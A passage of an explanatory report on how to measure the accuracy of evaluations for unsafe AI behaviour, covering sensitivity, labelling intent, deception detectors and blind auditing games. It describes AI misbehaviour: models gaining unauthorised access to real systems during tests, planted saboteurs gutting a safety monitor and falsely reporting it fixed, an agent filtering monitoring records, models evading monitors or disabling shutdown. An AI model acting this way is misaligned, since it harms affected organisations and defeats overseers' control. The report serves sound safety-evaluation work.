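# Reference standards for evaluating unsafe AI behaviour that is not observed in deployment

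## Why evaluations of unsafe behaviour need a reference standard

AI developers and government institutes test language models for unsafe behaviour, such as sabotaging a task, evading oversight or deceiving a user. An *evaluation* is any procedure that examines a model, or transcripts of what it did, and reports whether unsafe behaviour was found. Evaluations sometimes raise false alarms or miss unsafe behaviour. Measuring how often this happens requires running them on cases where the correct answer is already known, but such cases are scarce for unsafe AI behaviour.

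An audit by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, illustrates the problem. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, as research assistants inside a simulated AI company. Tasks included generating training data that would make a model less inclined to preserve itself, and each task gave the model opportunities to do the work badly on purpose. Another language model played the user and made up the tool outputs. A *grader*, meaning a language model with fixed instructions for labelling transcripts, then checked for sabotage and flagged a small share of the transcripts. People read a subset of the flagged transcripts and judged every one a false alarm, so the main result was no sabotage from any of the four models.

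Souly and colleagues claim only "initial evidence against" a tendency to sabotage safety research. They add that they might not catch a model that had the tendency, for instance if it held back until it was confident of getting away with it. They also found the grader hard to tune, because they had no confirmed sabotage to tune it on, and so relied on human readers. Someone deciding whether to deploy the new model therefore can't tell from this result alone whether the models are safe or whether the grader and readers are bad at spotting sabotage.

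### Sensitivity, specificity and the cell nobody can fill in

*Ground truth* is whether the behaviour is present. Evaluators rarely have direct access to it, so they score an evaluation against a *reference standard*, the best available way of establishing whether the behaviour is present. The term comes from medicine. *Comparison of methods to handle missing values in a continuous index test*, a paper on diagnostic accuracy, defines it in almost the same words for diseases. A *positive case* is a model, transcript or action in which the behaviour is present according to the reference standard.

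Suppose an evaluation covers 10,000 transcripts of a coding agent, and somebody knows which of them contain unsafe behaviour (the numbers are invented).

| | Sabotage present | Sabotage absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 198 | 258 |
| Not flagged | 40 | 9,702 | 9,742 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of truly positive cases that the evaluation flags (60 out of 100, or 60%). *Specificity* is the share of truly negative cases that it does not flag (9,702 out of 9,900, or 98%). *Prevalence* is the share of all cases that are truly positive (1%).

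Someone who has a result usually wants to know how likely it is to be right, which is its *predictive value*. Of the 258 flagged transcripts, 60 contain sabotage, so the positive predictive value is 23%. Of the 9,742 unflagged ones, 9,702 are clean, so the negative predictive value is 99.6%. The high negative predictive value is almost no evidence of quality, because an evaluation that never flagged anything would score 99.0% on the same transcripts.

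Predictive values also depend on prevalence. If only 10 of the 10,000 transcripts contained sabotage, the same evaluation would flag roughly 206 transcripts, of which 6 contained sabotage, and its positive predictive value would drop from 23% to 3%. A predictive value from a test set where misbehaviour is common therefore doesn't apply to ordinary use. Readers can easily make a related mistake with safety benchmarks by taking pass/fail proportions for probabilities of harm. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or only on such proportions. For an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, they multiplied the share of harmful requests it failed to refuse by how often such requests occur in a public collection of chats. Failure rates of 2.2% for self-harm and 4.9% for hateful content became about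 1 and 7 per 100,000 queries.

Now let the case be a whole model, and suppose the audit comes back clean. Bayes' rule gives the effect on the odds that the model is unsafe:

$$\text{odds after a clean audit} = \text{odds before} \times \frac{1 - \text{sensitivity}}{\text{specificity}}$$

Suppose the reader starts with a 10% suspicion and the audit's specificity is 98%. If its sensitivity is 90%, a clean audit lowers the suspicion to about 1%. At 60% sensitivity the suspicion falls to about 4%, and at 10% only to about 9%. The audit is worded identically in all three cases, so the reader can't tell which one applies until someone has measured the sensitivity or can at least argue for a range.

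Measuring it is hard because an auditor in the field never sees the full table. They see the right-hand column: 258 flagged, 9,742 not. Reading the flagged transcripts fills in the top row. The bottom row stays blank, and sensitivity depends on it. If 40 acts of sabotage are hiding there, sensitivity is 60%; if 940 are, it is 6%. When the audit has confirmed no cases at all, as at AISI, its sensitivity on those transcripts was zero if it missed even one case, and undefined if there was nothing to miss. (Zero finds still put a ceiling on how common the behaviour can be, but the ceiling depends on sensitivity as well.)

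### Why deployment leaves the bottom row blank

Several obstacles stand in the way of completing the table by releasing the model and watching what it does. It is useful to distinguish them because collecting more data removes only some of them.

Rarity is the one obstacle that more data could remove, at least in principle. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that OpenAI uses to forecast misbehaviour. The method takes real past conversations, regenerates the next reply with the new model, and examines the results. The paper notes that a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to show up in a simulation of 1 million. The chance is about 10%, and it would rise to 95% with 30 million conversations. The study itself covered only about 1.3 million.

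Simulating more conversations helps much less when unsafe behaviour occurs but goes unrecognised. An audit that overlooks some form of deception in a thousand transcripts will also overlook it in ten million. Williams and colleagues note that, once the conversations are representative, coverage depends on both simulating enough of them and using an audit sensitive enough to detect the behaviour.

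This has already happened on a small scale. In July 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test, Anthropic went back through 141,006 of its own cybersecurity evaluation runs. It found three incidents in which a Claude model had reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to a real organisation's production systems. CyberScoop reported that two of the three organisations had not detected the intrusion before someone contacted them. These were test runs rather than customer traffic, but the transcripts were already on file, and Anthropic found the intrusions by searching them again with a new question.

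Automated monitors don't necessarily close this gap. One of the intruding models, Mythos 5, noticed signs that it was on the open internet but then reasoned its way back to believing that everything was simulated. According to *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic's monitor would probably not have flagged that behaviour, because the model's faulty reasoning would have made its actions look justified. Behaviour that nobody has thought of is even harder to recognise, and few people are looking for it. Yu and colleagues found that 81% of the benchmarks they reviewed test only for risks defined in advance.

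Some records are unavailable to evaluators or do not exist. The OpenAI study drew mainly on ChatGPT conversations from users who let the company use their data to improve its models. Its main analysis left out temporary chats, employee traffic, enterprise customers, traffic through the programming interface, the coding product Codex, and any conversation with a file attached. There are good privacy reasons for some of these exclusions and technical ones for the rest. But if a model misbehaves mostly when a company runs it as an agent on its own systems, another million consumer chats won't reveal that misbehaviour. Evaluators would need the missing kind of record, which researchers outside the developer mostly cannot access.

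Selective review is easier to overlook. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports OpenAI's account of a monitor that had watched its internal coding agents for five months. Across tens of millions of trajectories, about 1,000 conversations set off moderate-severity alerts, many of them deliberate tests by staff, and no real conversation reached the highest severity. Human teams reviewed the alerts. OpenAI can learn about false alarms from these reviews, which cover the top row of the table. More months of monitoring would only add cases to both rows.

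OpenAI offers one check on the bottom row: the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately. This is evidence of the monitor's sensitivity, but it is limited because employees report only what they notice, and a model that hid its actions from the monitor might hide them from employees too. A more direct check is to have people read a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag. In the invented table, 1,000 unflagged transcripts would contain about 4 of the 40 missed cases. If the behaviour were a thousand times rarer, a sample of that size would most likely contain none.

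Finally, the conditions that would bring the behaviour out may not have arisen. A model might be waiting until it is sure of not being caught, or it might not have noticed a reason to act. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from Reflection AI, a developer of open-weight models, gives an example of the second case. It describes automated audits in which a model doing an unrelated job comes across a chance to weaken a control over itself. The company's own model, Beam, never took the chance in the three scenarios about resisting shutdown or the six about subverting oversight. But the company warns against reading too much into low scores, because several of the models it used for comparison scored zero on copying themselves out without ever considering it. They hadn't noticed that the coming shutdown would cut their work short. Their scores describe the transcripts correctly but don't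 show what the models would do if they did notice.

Past records, however many there are, cannot show how a model behaves in conditions they do not contain. The problem is worse when a new model has new tools or permissions, because old conversations contain few opportunities to misuse them. Williams and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own method. The right conditions might eventually arise in deployment, but waiting for them means letting the harm happen. Evaluators can instead create the conditions artificially, but they then have to show that the model acts in the artificial setting as it would in the real one.

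### What can stand in for the truth

Evaluators therefore get their positive cases from elsewhere. They have four main substitutes for ground truth:

- Planted models, which researchers deliberately train to show a known unwanted behaviour so that they can check whether an audit finds it, as in *AuditBench* (2026), a test of auditing techniques on models with hidden behaviours.
- Deployment traffic, in which evaluators measure how often a behaviour occurs in real use and compare the result with what the evaluation predicted.
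- Known incidents, failures that came to light through harm or investigation and that an evaluation ought to have caught; *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) cites 233 entries in the AI Incident Database for 2024, 56% more than the year before.
- Labels from experts or graders, where people or language models read transcripts and their verdict counts as the truth.

All of these are approximations, so sensitivity is always measured against a particular reference. For example, an evaluation that finds 90% of planted saboteurs may find a different percentage of saboteurs that were not planted.

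Medicine has long faced the same problem, because many diseases have no perfect test. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), an update of a 2007 review, surveys ways to judge a medical test when the perfect reference, or "gold standard", is missing or incomplete.

An imperfect reference standard can substantially change a test's measured accuracy. *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) reanalyses a case in which doctors scored a cell test for precancerous lesions in patients with HIV against a punch biopsy. If the biopsy is treated as infallible, the cell test has a sensitivity of 0.65. But the biopsy itself has a sensitivity of only 0.74 and a specificity of 0.91, and one standard correction for those errors raises the cell test's sensitivity to 0.89.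 In other circumstances, an imperfect reference can make a test look better than it is.

That correction was possible because an earlier study had measured the biopsy's own error rates. An evaluator who scores a sabotage audit against expert or grader labels also needs to know the labels' error rates, and may first have to run a study to measure them. The evaluator also faces a problem that the doctors did not, because a language model can recognise that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

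## Deciding what counts as a case of unsafe behaviour

Anyone validating a sabotage audit first has to decide what counts as a case. They need to choose a *unit*, the thing that gets a label (a model, a single reply, a whole interaction or a deployed system), and a *criterion*, the condition that makes the label positive. The doctors who scored a cell test against a biopsy already knew that the unit was a patient and the criterion was a lesion. In a sabotage audit, both choices change which cases count as positive, so the same evaluation can have quite different sensitivities.

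### One transcript, three criteria

Singh, Kroiz and colleagues, in *Why Did My Model Do That?*, imagine that an AI company catches its coding agent putting a bug in the code that monitors the agent. The bug looks like proof of *scheming*, the covert pursuit of goals that the agent's developers or users do not share, but the agent may have been confused or made a mistake, since language models often do strange things.

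Whether the agent's behaviour counts as unsafe depends heavily on the criterion, as some invented details show. A developer asks the agent to speed up the monitoring code and forbids any change to what the code records. The agent falsely writes in its notes that one type of entry is a duplicate, then adds a filter that drops those entries. A colleague spots the filter in code review, so it never runs.

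| Criterion | What a labeller must establish | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful outcome | The company lost monitoring records | Negative |
| Rule broken | The agent changed what the code records | Positive |
| Intent | The agent meant to hide something | Undecidable from this transcript |

The outcome label would have been positive if the colleague had been on holiday, even with the agent behaving exactly as it did, and so would the intent label if the agent had written in its notes that it wanted to avoid being watched.

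The best criterion depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Outcomes matter most to an operator estimating damage, while intent matters more for predicting what the agent will do when it has better opportunities. Singh and colleagues point out that intent also affects the remedy, since a scheming model and a confused one need very different fixes. Some published criteria mix the two. In *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has scored 44 cases for deception and for "overreach", which is how far an agent knowingly went beyond its task and so depends partly on intent. METR also sorts the cases into four tiers by the level of oversight that would have been needed to catch or stop the agent. This is easier to judge from outside, but METR warns that public accounts of many incidents contain too little detail for easy grading.

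### The unit, and the level of the claim

The choice of unit can change the results just as much. Suppose 5 conversations out of 1,000 contain unsafe replies, with 16 in one conversation and one in each of the other four. An evaluation that flags only the 16 replies in the first conversation has a sensitivity of 80% per reply and 20% per conversation.

The unit also limits what an evaluator can conclude. Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026), in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, argue that people who make claims about alignment should tie them to the level at which they collected the evidence. Their levels (model, response, interaction and deployment) correspond to the four units above. They write deployed behaviour as

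$$B = f(M, S, C)$$

where *M* is the model's weights, *S* is the *scaffolding* around the model (prompt, memory, tools, interface) and *C* is the context (users, task, oversight). Evidence about *M* alone settles *B* only if *S* and *C* stay fixed or make no difference.

One example compares two clinical systems built on the same model. The first passes a user's question about a drug interaction to the model and returns its first answer. The second makes the model ask about the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. Only the second system withholds a recommendation when information is missing, and no test of the model alone could reveal this difference.

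An evaluator who measures a scaffold's effect on one model cannot assume it will be the same on others. Vishwarupe and colleagues had coders score 180 transcripts from three models under four scaffolds, without telling them which scaffold was used. One score, from 0 to 2, measured how well the replies helped a user check them. A prompt designed to encourage this raised Claude Opus 4.7's average from 0.42 to 2.00, while GPT-4o stayed at 0.33 under every scaffold. The experiment had 15 transcripts per combination of model and scaffold and measured a property quite different from sabotage, so it shows that a scaffold's effect can fail to carry over between models but not how often this happens.

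By this standard, the AISI audit supports a claim about four models working as research assistants in one simulated company. Anyone who wants to extend the claim to a customer's system needs evidence from that system or an argument that the differences don't matter.

### Why intent is so hard to label

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) of Google DeepMind explain in detail why intent is hard to judge. They consider methods for detecting *strategic deception*, in which a model systematically tries to cause a false belief in someone to achieve something. Testing such a detector requires examples that researchers can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks them.

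They adapt a scale of deception from a 1986 book on animal behaviour:

- Passive deception involves no act at all. A stick insect's body misleads predators whatever the insect does.
- Conditioned deception responds to circumstances but requires no view of anyone's mind. A dog may whine at the door because whining has got it into the garden before. Similarly, researchers have trained a model to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice.
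- Tactical deception happens because of its effect on what someone else believes. A poker player bluffs to make an opponent fold, and would play differently if she thought the opponent saw through it.

Smith and colleagues want researchers to test detectors on tactical deception. Developers can measure a behaviour like flattery directly and train it away, but a tactically deceptive model might try to defeat the measurement.

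Tactical deception and a conditioned response can produce the same transcript. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications, and a second copy of the model then made the decision. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe disfavoured applicants in more critical language, which got past the monitor. It might have planned to conceal what it was doing, or training might have left it with a habit of harsher wording. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training was so narrow, but they say further investigation is needed to find out. Their general method is to vary the prompt to change what the model has reason to believe, and see whether its behaviour changes too.

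Role-play creates a different ambiguity. MASK, a benchmark of honesty, includes a scenario whose *system prompt* (the standing instructions that precede a conversation) casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents. Only the agent knows that there has been an incident, and the President asks whether everything is secure. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that it was, in a reply full of narration about its rigid posture and racing adrenaline. Under MASK's procedure, the reply counts as dishonest because it contradicts the facts in the prompt. Smith and colleagues compare the model to a novelist and doubt that it was trying to fool anyone.

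Smith and colleagues also asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in deployment. The larger and newer models generally found most of the prompts unconvincing, and Gemini 2.5 Pro often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written them. Smith and colleagues admit that the question may have made the models suspicious, so the answers don't establish how Gemini understood the scenario while playing its role in it.

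A prompt can also change what a model believes. Researchers often establish a belief in one conversation and then label the model deceptive if it contradicts that belief in another. Smith and colleagues told Gemini in its system prompt that it was Qwen, a different company's model. A labeller could easily score Gemini's later claim to be Qwen as a lie, but the researchers found it very hard to talk the model out of it. When the prompt said "Pretend you are Qwen" instead, telling the model to stop role-playing was enough to make it drop the claim. They take this contrast as evidence that the first prompt really changed the model's belief, in which case the claim was honest, and that Gemini wasn't merely obeying its instructions. The contrast isn't conclusive, though, because an instruction to pretend more or less implies that the model should stop when asked.

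These difficulties have a common source. Observers can often work out any one of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions from the other two. Biologists can usually guess what an animal wants, so they can infer its beliefs from what it does. Nobody can guess as reliably what a language model wants, and in a plain chat its only action is to write more text.

### Five workarounds and what they leave unsolved

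Smith and colleagues consider five ways round these problems. They think all of them are worth pursuing and none is enough.

Researchers could label *known falsehoods*, meaning statements the model believes are untrue, whatever their purpose. These are easier to elicit than strategic deception, but labellers still have to establish what the model believes, so role-play and changeable beliefs cause the same problems as before. The label also depends on which statement the labeller checks. In another MASK scenario, a model answers questions for a church with a rodent infestation, and a visitor asks whether the staff know of any rodents. The model admits to a minor problem, then invents reassuring details, including a professional pest control service. MASK counts this as honest because the model told the truth about the only statement tested, that the staff knew of rodents. A grader that read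 the whole transcript called it deceptive. The two methods often disagreed, and when Smith and colleagues read the examples, they frequently sided with the grader.

A model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes out before it answers or acts, is another possible source of labels. If a model writes that it intends to mislead the user, there is usually little doubt about the label, and Smith and colleagues accept such labels as sound for the models of late 2025. They object that any deception the model doesn't write about gets labelled "honest". Suppose 100 transcripts are deceptive and the model states its intent in 60 of them. A detector that flags 57 of those 60 and 4 of the other 40 has a true sensitivity of 61%. Measured against chain-of-thought labels, its sensitivity is 95%, and the 4 other detections count as false alarms. A detector that only searched for talk of deception would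 also score very well against these labels.

Later work suggests that such mismatches do occur. *SchemeArena* (2026), a stress test of five AI agents, found that pressure often led agents to reason about scheming without acting on it, and that agents sometimes schemed without any such reasoning. A motive that appears in the text also may not be what drives the behaviour. According to *If we had a misalignment warning shot, would we be able to tell?*, Macar and colleagues found that sentences about self-preservation had a negligible effect on how often a model used blackmail. Smith and colleagues also expect chain-of-thought labels to become less complete, because future models may do more reasoning without writing it down, encode what they write, or stop reasoning in natural language.

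Researchers can also *fine-tune* a model (train it further) to lie or to hold a belief they have chosen. The next section covers such planted models. Standard fine-tuning shapes actions, so a model trained to lie may have acquired only a reflex, and labelling its lies as intentional may be wrong. Training on documents about a fictional world only sometimes implants a belief, so researchers still have to check whether it did. If they also train the model to hide the belief, they can't check by asking it. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect other behaviour, such as a belief about the user's gender.

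Studying cases in the wild gives labellers more evidence, because they can compare what an agent does with what it says. It also introduces more rival explanations, which are hard to rule out even in controlled settings. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes models that disabled a shutdown mechanism while solving maths problems, even when told not to. This looked like self-preservation, but closer study showed that the models were confused. In other tests, Gemini 3.1 Pro often treated its environment as a puzzle or as a simulation without consequences. Smith and colleagues add that current models may not deceive strategically in natural settings at all, which would leave no cases of such deception to collect.

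The remaining option is to develop a detector on simple deception and hope that it generalises to strategic deception, which Smith and colleagues think it might. But nobody could show that it does without examples of strategic deception to test it on, and a developer would want that evidence before pausing a deployment because the detector raised an alarm.

One proposal for future work would test a lie detector without labelling individual lies. Two equally capable players compete in a game that rewards lying, and only one has the detector. If that player wins clearly more than half the time, the detector is useful. But the detector might have learned something about the game instead of about lying. In Werewolf, for example, a player's secret role largely determines whether lying helps them, so a detector could do well by identifying the role.

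### Outcome labels and intent labels

Labelling is much easier when the criterion is an outcome. A researcher who runs an agent in a simulated company can check whether it copied the protected files or removed the access control. *Misalignment classifiers*, a LessWrong post, contrasts *control monitors*, which exist to prevent specified bad outcomes, with classifiers that label transcripts as intentionally misaligned. Researchers can test a control monitor by staging attacks, then checking whether each one succeeded and whether the monitor caught it. No event in the simulation can settle whether an intent label is right. The post explains that intent depends on the agent as well as the transcript, since the same wrong answer may be a mistake by one agent and sabotage by another. Searching harder for transcripts that fool the classifier doesn't help, because the search drifts towards transcripts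 that people can't label either.

The share of ambiguous cases can be large. For the post, researchers read 25 transcripts that an early classifier had flagged and judged 6 to be intentional misalignment, 5 to be false alarms and 14 to be ambiguous. The classifier's positive predictive value was 24% if all the ambiguous cases were innocent and 80% if none were.

Research on human lying has a similar problem. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports on software that detects lies in text. Only 12% of the reports used tasks that let researchers fully verify the statements. Another 38% mostly assigned participants to lie or tell the truth and relied on them to comply. Reported accuracy was about 6 percentage points higher in studies that relied on compliance than in those with verifiable labels, and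 about 5 points lower in studies that inferred lies from plausible evidence such as judges' decisions. Other differences between the studies may explain part of this 11-point gap, but it is large for a field whose average accuracy is 74%.

Outcome labels miss failed attempts, such as the filter that never ran, and models that are waiting for a better opportunity, since these have not yet produced an outcome to label. They also include accidents. When Mythos 5 broke into a real organisation's systems after reasoning that everything was simulated, the outcome was unauthorised access, whatever the model intended.

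A workable compromise is to label outcomes or broken rules first, then investigate intent only in the positive cases. *Model Incrimination*, which investigates whether malign intent lies behind concerning behaviour, uses six test environments and a protocol that starts by generating hypotheses about the cause. Investigators can then test the hypotheses by editing the prompt and rerunning the model. Tools that read a model's internal activations cannot yet replace these experiments. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) gave such tools to AI agents that had to predict the results of prompt-editing experiments, and the agents did no better than others that had only read the transcript. Prompt edits can also mislead, because an investigator who tries enough of them can probably find one that makes the misbehaviour disappear. It is therefore safer to choose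 the edits in advance.

### Writing the definition before seeing any results

An evaluator who writes the case definition after reading the results may unintentionally choose one under which the evaluation performs well.

A small change in the threshold for counting a case can have a large effect on the total. *Scheming in the wild* (Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs, 2026) collected transcripts that people had posted on X and used a language model to score them for signs of scheming on a nine-point rubric. It counted incidents that scored at least 5, which required clear evidence of misaligned or covert behaviour and no equally plausible mundane explanation. This produced 698 incidents, 516 of which scored exactly 5, so a threshold of 6 would have left 182. When two experts scored 52 of the posts by hand, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. That is respectable,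 but experts with this level of agreement will still often differ by a point.

Vishwarupe and colleagues took useful precautions when they audited benchmarks. They wrote a description of each score before scoring began, and they required the two outside coders to back every non-zero score with a quotation. A trial on two benchmarks exposed two ambiguous descriptions, which they tightened before the coders scored the rest. Agreement was 0.85 overall but only 0.58 on whether a benchmark tests how models handle unclear requests, which is probably easier to label than intent.

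For the monitoring example, a definition might run as follows:

- The unit is one agent run, from the developer's request to the agent's final message, with all its tool calls and any chain of thought.
- A run is positive if the agent changes what the monitoring code records after instructions not to, whether or not the change takes effect.
- A run is negative if the log is complete and shows no such change.
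- A run is undecidable if part of the log is missing, if the instructions could reasonably permit the change, or if the labellers still disagree after discussion.
- Two people label each run without seeing the evaluation's verdict. For positive runs they also record intent as deliberate, mistaken or undecidable, and quote their evidence.
- The labels apply to the model version, prompts, tools and permissions that the evaluator lists alongside them.

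A separate class for undecidable cases lets readers see how much those cases affect an evaluation's results. Shaffer Shane and colleagues told their scoring model to treat doubtful cases as mundane errors, which makes sense for a cautious count of incidents. In a reference standard, the same rule would make doubtful cases negatives, so flagging one would count as a false alarm. Suppose an evaluation finds 30 of 40 clear positives and also flags 5 of 20 undecidable runs. Its sensitivity on the clear cases is 75%. Depending on which undecidable runs were actually unsafe, its sensitivity across all runs could be anywhere from 55% (30 out of 55) to 78% (35 out of 45).

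*Misalignment classifiers* mentions the stricter but expensive option of accepting only cases that ten experts unanimously call positive. These labels would be very reliable but would cover only blatant cases. An evaluation probably finds blatant cases more easily, so its measured sensitivity would overstate how well it detects behaviour that an agent tried to disguise.

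## Testing audits on models with planted misbehaviour

Researchers avoid much of the trouble with labels when they plant the behaviour themselves and then see whether auditors who know nothing about the training can find it. This exercise, a *blind auditing game*, has six steps:

1. Train a model to show a chosen behaviour.
2. Confirm that it shows the behaviour on tasks outside its training data.
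3. Add clean models that resemble it in other respects.
4. Give the whole set to auditors who don't know which models are which.
5. Fix the auditors' time, their tools and the rule for scoring their answers.
6. Count the planted models they flag (hits) and the clean models they flag (false alarms).

The unit is normally a whole model, so the hits give the audit's sensitivity and the false alarms its specificity.

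### The first game, and why later ones added clean models

The format goes back to Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). The researchers wanted a model that secretly aimed to get high scores from a *reward model*, the program that grades a chatbot's answers during training. They invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as overrating any recipe that contains chocolate. They taught Claude 3.5 Haiku that the errors were real, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and never to admit why it did so.

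The researchers confirmed the model's aim by testing it on errors they had not trained it to exploit, and it exploited those too. The only connection between the 52 behaviours is the belief that they earn high scores, so the researchers concluded that the model was pursuing high scores and had not just learned the 47 trained behaviours as separate habits.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing how it was trained. To win, a team had to trace the behaviour to reward-model errors and list them. Three teams did, and the quickest found the crucial training documents after 90 minutes of work by one researcher. The fourth team, the only one without access to the training data, failed. Anthropic advises against drawing strong conclusions from comparing the teams, partly because there may be no small set of documents that explains a real defect.

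The game used one model, and the teams knew that something was wrong with it. It therefore tested whether auditors could diagnose a defect, but not whether they would report one in a model that had none. An auditor who flags every model has a sensitivity of 100%, so a test also needs clean models to measure false positives. The clean models need some extra training too, because otherwise auditors could identify the defective models just by detecting which ones had been altered.

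Blinding prevents auditors from being biased by knowing which model has the planted sabotage. An auditor who knows will tend to read a strange bug in that model's code as sabotage and the same bug in a clean model as a mistake. They are also likely to keep searching that model until they find something. Auditors don't have this knowledge in a real audit, so an unblinded test would overstate sensitivity. Blinding takes some care because auditors can learn the answer from a file name or a colleague, and no one can take the same test twice.

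### Automated auditors

Language models can repeat the same audit as often as researchers like, because each copy starts with no memory of the answer. In 2025 Anthropic built three auditing agents and tested them on models with planted behaviours.

The first agent, an investigator, won the reward-model game 13% of the time. Pooling the findings of many investigators working in parallel raised this to 42%. The researchers had also used that game to develop the agent, so both figures may overstate its ability. The second agent writes a test for a behaviour that a researcher has described. In 88% of runs, its test distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it.

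The third agent's task is closest to a pre-release audit because nobody tells the agent what to look for. It holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model and reports anything that seems concerning. It uncovered 7 of 10 implanted behaviours, but a person had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced, so the score reflects the work of both the agent and the reviewer.

Anthropic later released *Petri* (2025), a tool of this third kind. A researcher writes *seed instructions*, which are short descriptions of scenarios. For each one, an auditor model invents the setting, plays the user and makes up the tool outputs, while the model under test (the target) responds. A judge model then scores the transcript on 36 default dimensions, including deception of the user and self-preservation. Anthropic warns that a model's overall scores rarely mean much in absolute terms, because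 many of the seed instructions aren't designed to bring out the behaviour being scored. Comparisons between models are usually more informative.

Petri's error rates matter beyond research because Anthropic has used the tool in its alignment assessment of every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and AISI has made it a major part of its sabotage tests. Meridian Labs, a nonprofit that works on evaluations, now develops it.

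### Three saboteurs and two clean models

In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested a light version of the audit that Anthropic runs before releasing a model. They started from a variant of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with inside knowledge of the company. To make three saboteurs, they told a copy of the model to sabotage Anthropic's work, then trained on its responses with the instruction removed. They also trained one saboteur on invented documents that gave it a motive. The two clean models were the starting variant and a copy trained further on documents derived from Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave.

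To confirm that the planting had worked, the researchers ran all five models on held-out tasks and used two graders to check for sabotage. One grader flagged any flaw that might indicate sabotage, and it found some in the clean models as well. The other counted only clear signals, such as destructive actions that no mistake could explain. It sometimes found sabotage by the saboteur models but never by the clean ones.

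An internal version of Petri then generated about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seed instructions, with the settings Anthropic would use in a real audit. Bowman, who does the equivalent job in those audits, had two hours to review the results and judge each model.

Bowman identified all five correctly. He put the chance that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each clean model. The evidence against the saboteurs was often blatant. One of them, asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, emptied its lists of warning patterns and reported that the service was fixed. One clean model, acting as a monitor, also filed a plainly false report, but Bowman found no second example of clear sabotage.

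The agent did much worse alone. Its summary report and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs, although it had scored nearly all the incriminating transcripts correctly. The evidence was lost when the agent combined its results. To take invented numbers, if 10 of 2,100 transcripts score the maximum of 10 and the rest average 2, the overall average is 2.04. That is too small a rise to notice, especially when clean models also sometimes misbehave erratically. Bowman found the other two saboteurs by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. High scores for unprompted bizarre behaviour led him to many of the incriminating ones.

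The choice of clean models had a large effect on this result. Both had higher misalignment scores than the Claude Sonnet 4.5 that customers use, and Treutlein and colleagues say the agent would have exposed all three saboteurs unaided if they had compared the saboteurs with that version. The agent could have scored one or three out of three on the same transcripts, depending on the comparison. The harder comparison is more useful, since a developer auditing a new model can't assume that its ordinary misbehaviour will be as rare as the last model's.

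Treutlein and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the sabotage was overt. They did not train the saboteurs to evade the audit, and all three sometimes acted in ways that were clearly deliberate. If a model only slightly underperformed, no single transcript would prove sabotage. Auditors would have to compare its average performance across many tasks, which Anthropic's agents had not yet done effectively. The saboteurs also misbehaved in some coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. Some also stated their intentions in writing, perhaps because of how the researchers had trained them.

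### How little five models can prove

Three hits out of three is a perfect score, but it leaves the audit's true sensitivity very uncertain. If that sensitivity is *s* and the planted models are independent cases, the chance of finding all *n* of them is *s* multiplied by itself *n* times. A one-sided 95% lower bound is the value of *s* at which this chance drops to 5%:

$$s^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad s = 0.05^{1/n}$$

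For three out of three the bound is 37%. An audit that misses most saboteurs could still have found these three with a bit of luck. The same sum for the two clean models gives a lower bound on specificity of 22%. (When there are misses, the bound comes from the binomial distribution: it is the rate at which a result at least this good would have a 5% chance.)

| Correct verdicts | Lower bound on the true rate |
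|---|---|
| 2 of 2 | 22% |
| 3 of 3 | 37% |
| 7 of 10 | 39% |
| 10 of 10 | 74% |
| 29 of 29 | 90% |
| 45 of 46 | 90% |
| 59 of 59 | 95% |

The 2025 agent's 7 out of 10 supports a slightly higher minimum sensitivity than three out of three does, despite the lower success rate. Claiming a sensitivity of at least 90% requires 29 planted models with no misses, or 46 with one miss. Few auditing games come near that size, though Anthropic's AuditBench, with 56 models, could support such a claim.

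The result from Treutlein and colleagues is decent evidence that the audit beats guessing, since an auditor who tossed a coin for each model would have only a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right. It is much weaker evidence of how much a clean audit should reduce a reader's suspicion of a model. A clean audit would reduce a 10% suspicion to almost zero if the audit's sensitivity is close to 100%, but only to about 7% if its sensitivity is 37%, even if the audit never raises a false alarm.

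The bounds also assume that the cases are independent, but the three saboteurs came from one base model and had the same victim, so an auditor who could spot one was probably more likely to spot the others. The investigator's 42% measures how reliably it finds one defect. Auditing the same model a thousand more times would make that figure more precise, but wouldn't show how well the investigator finds a different defect.

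### Harder games

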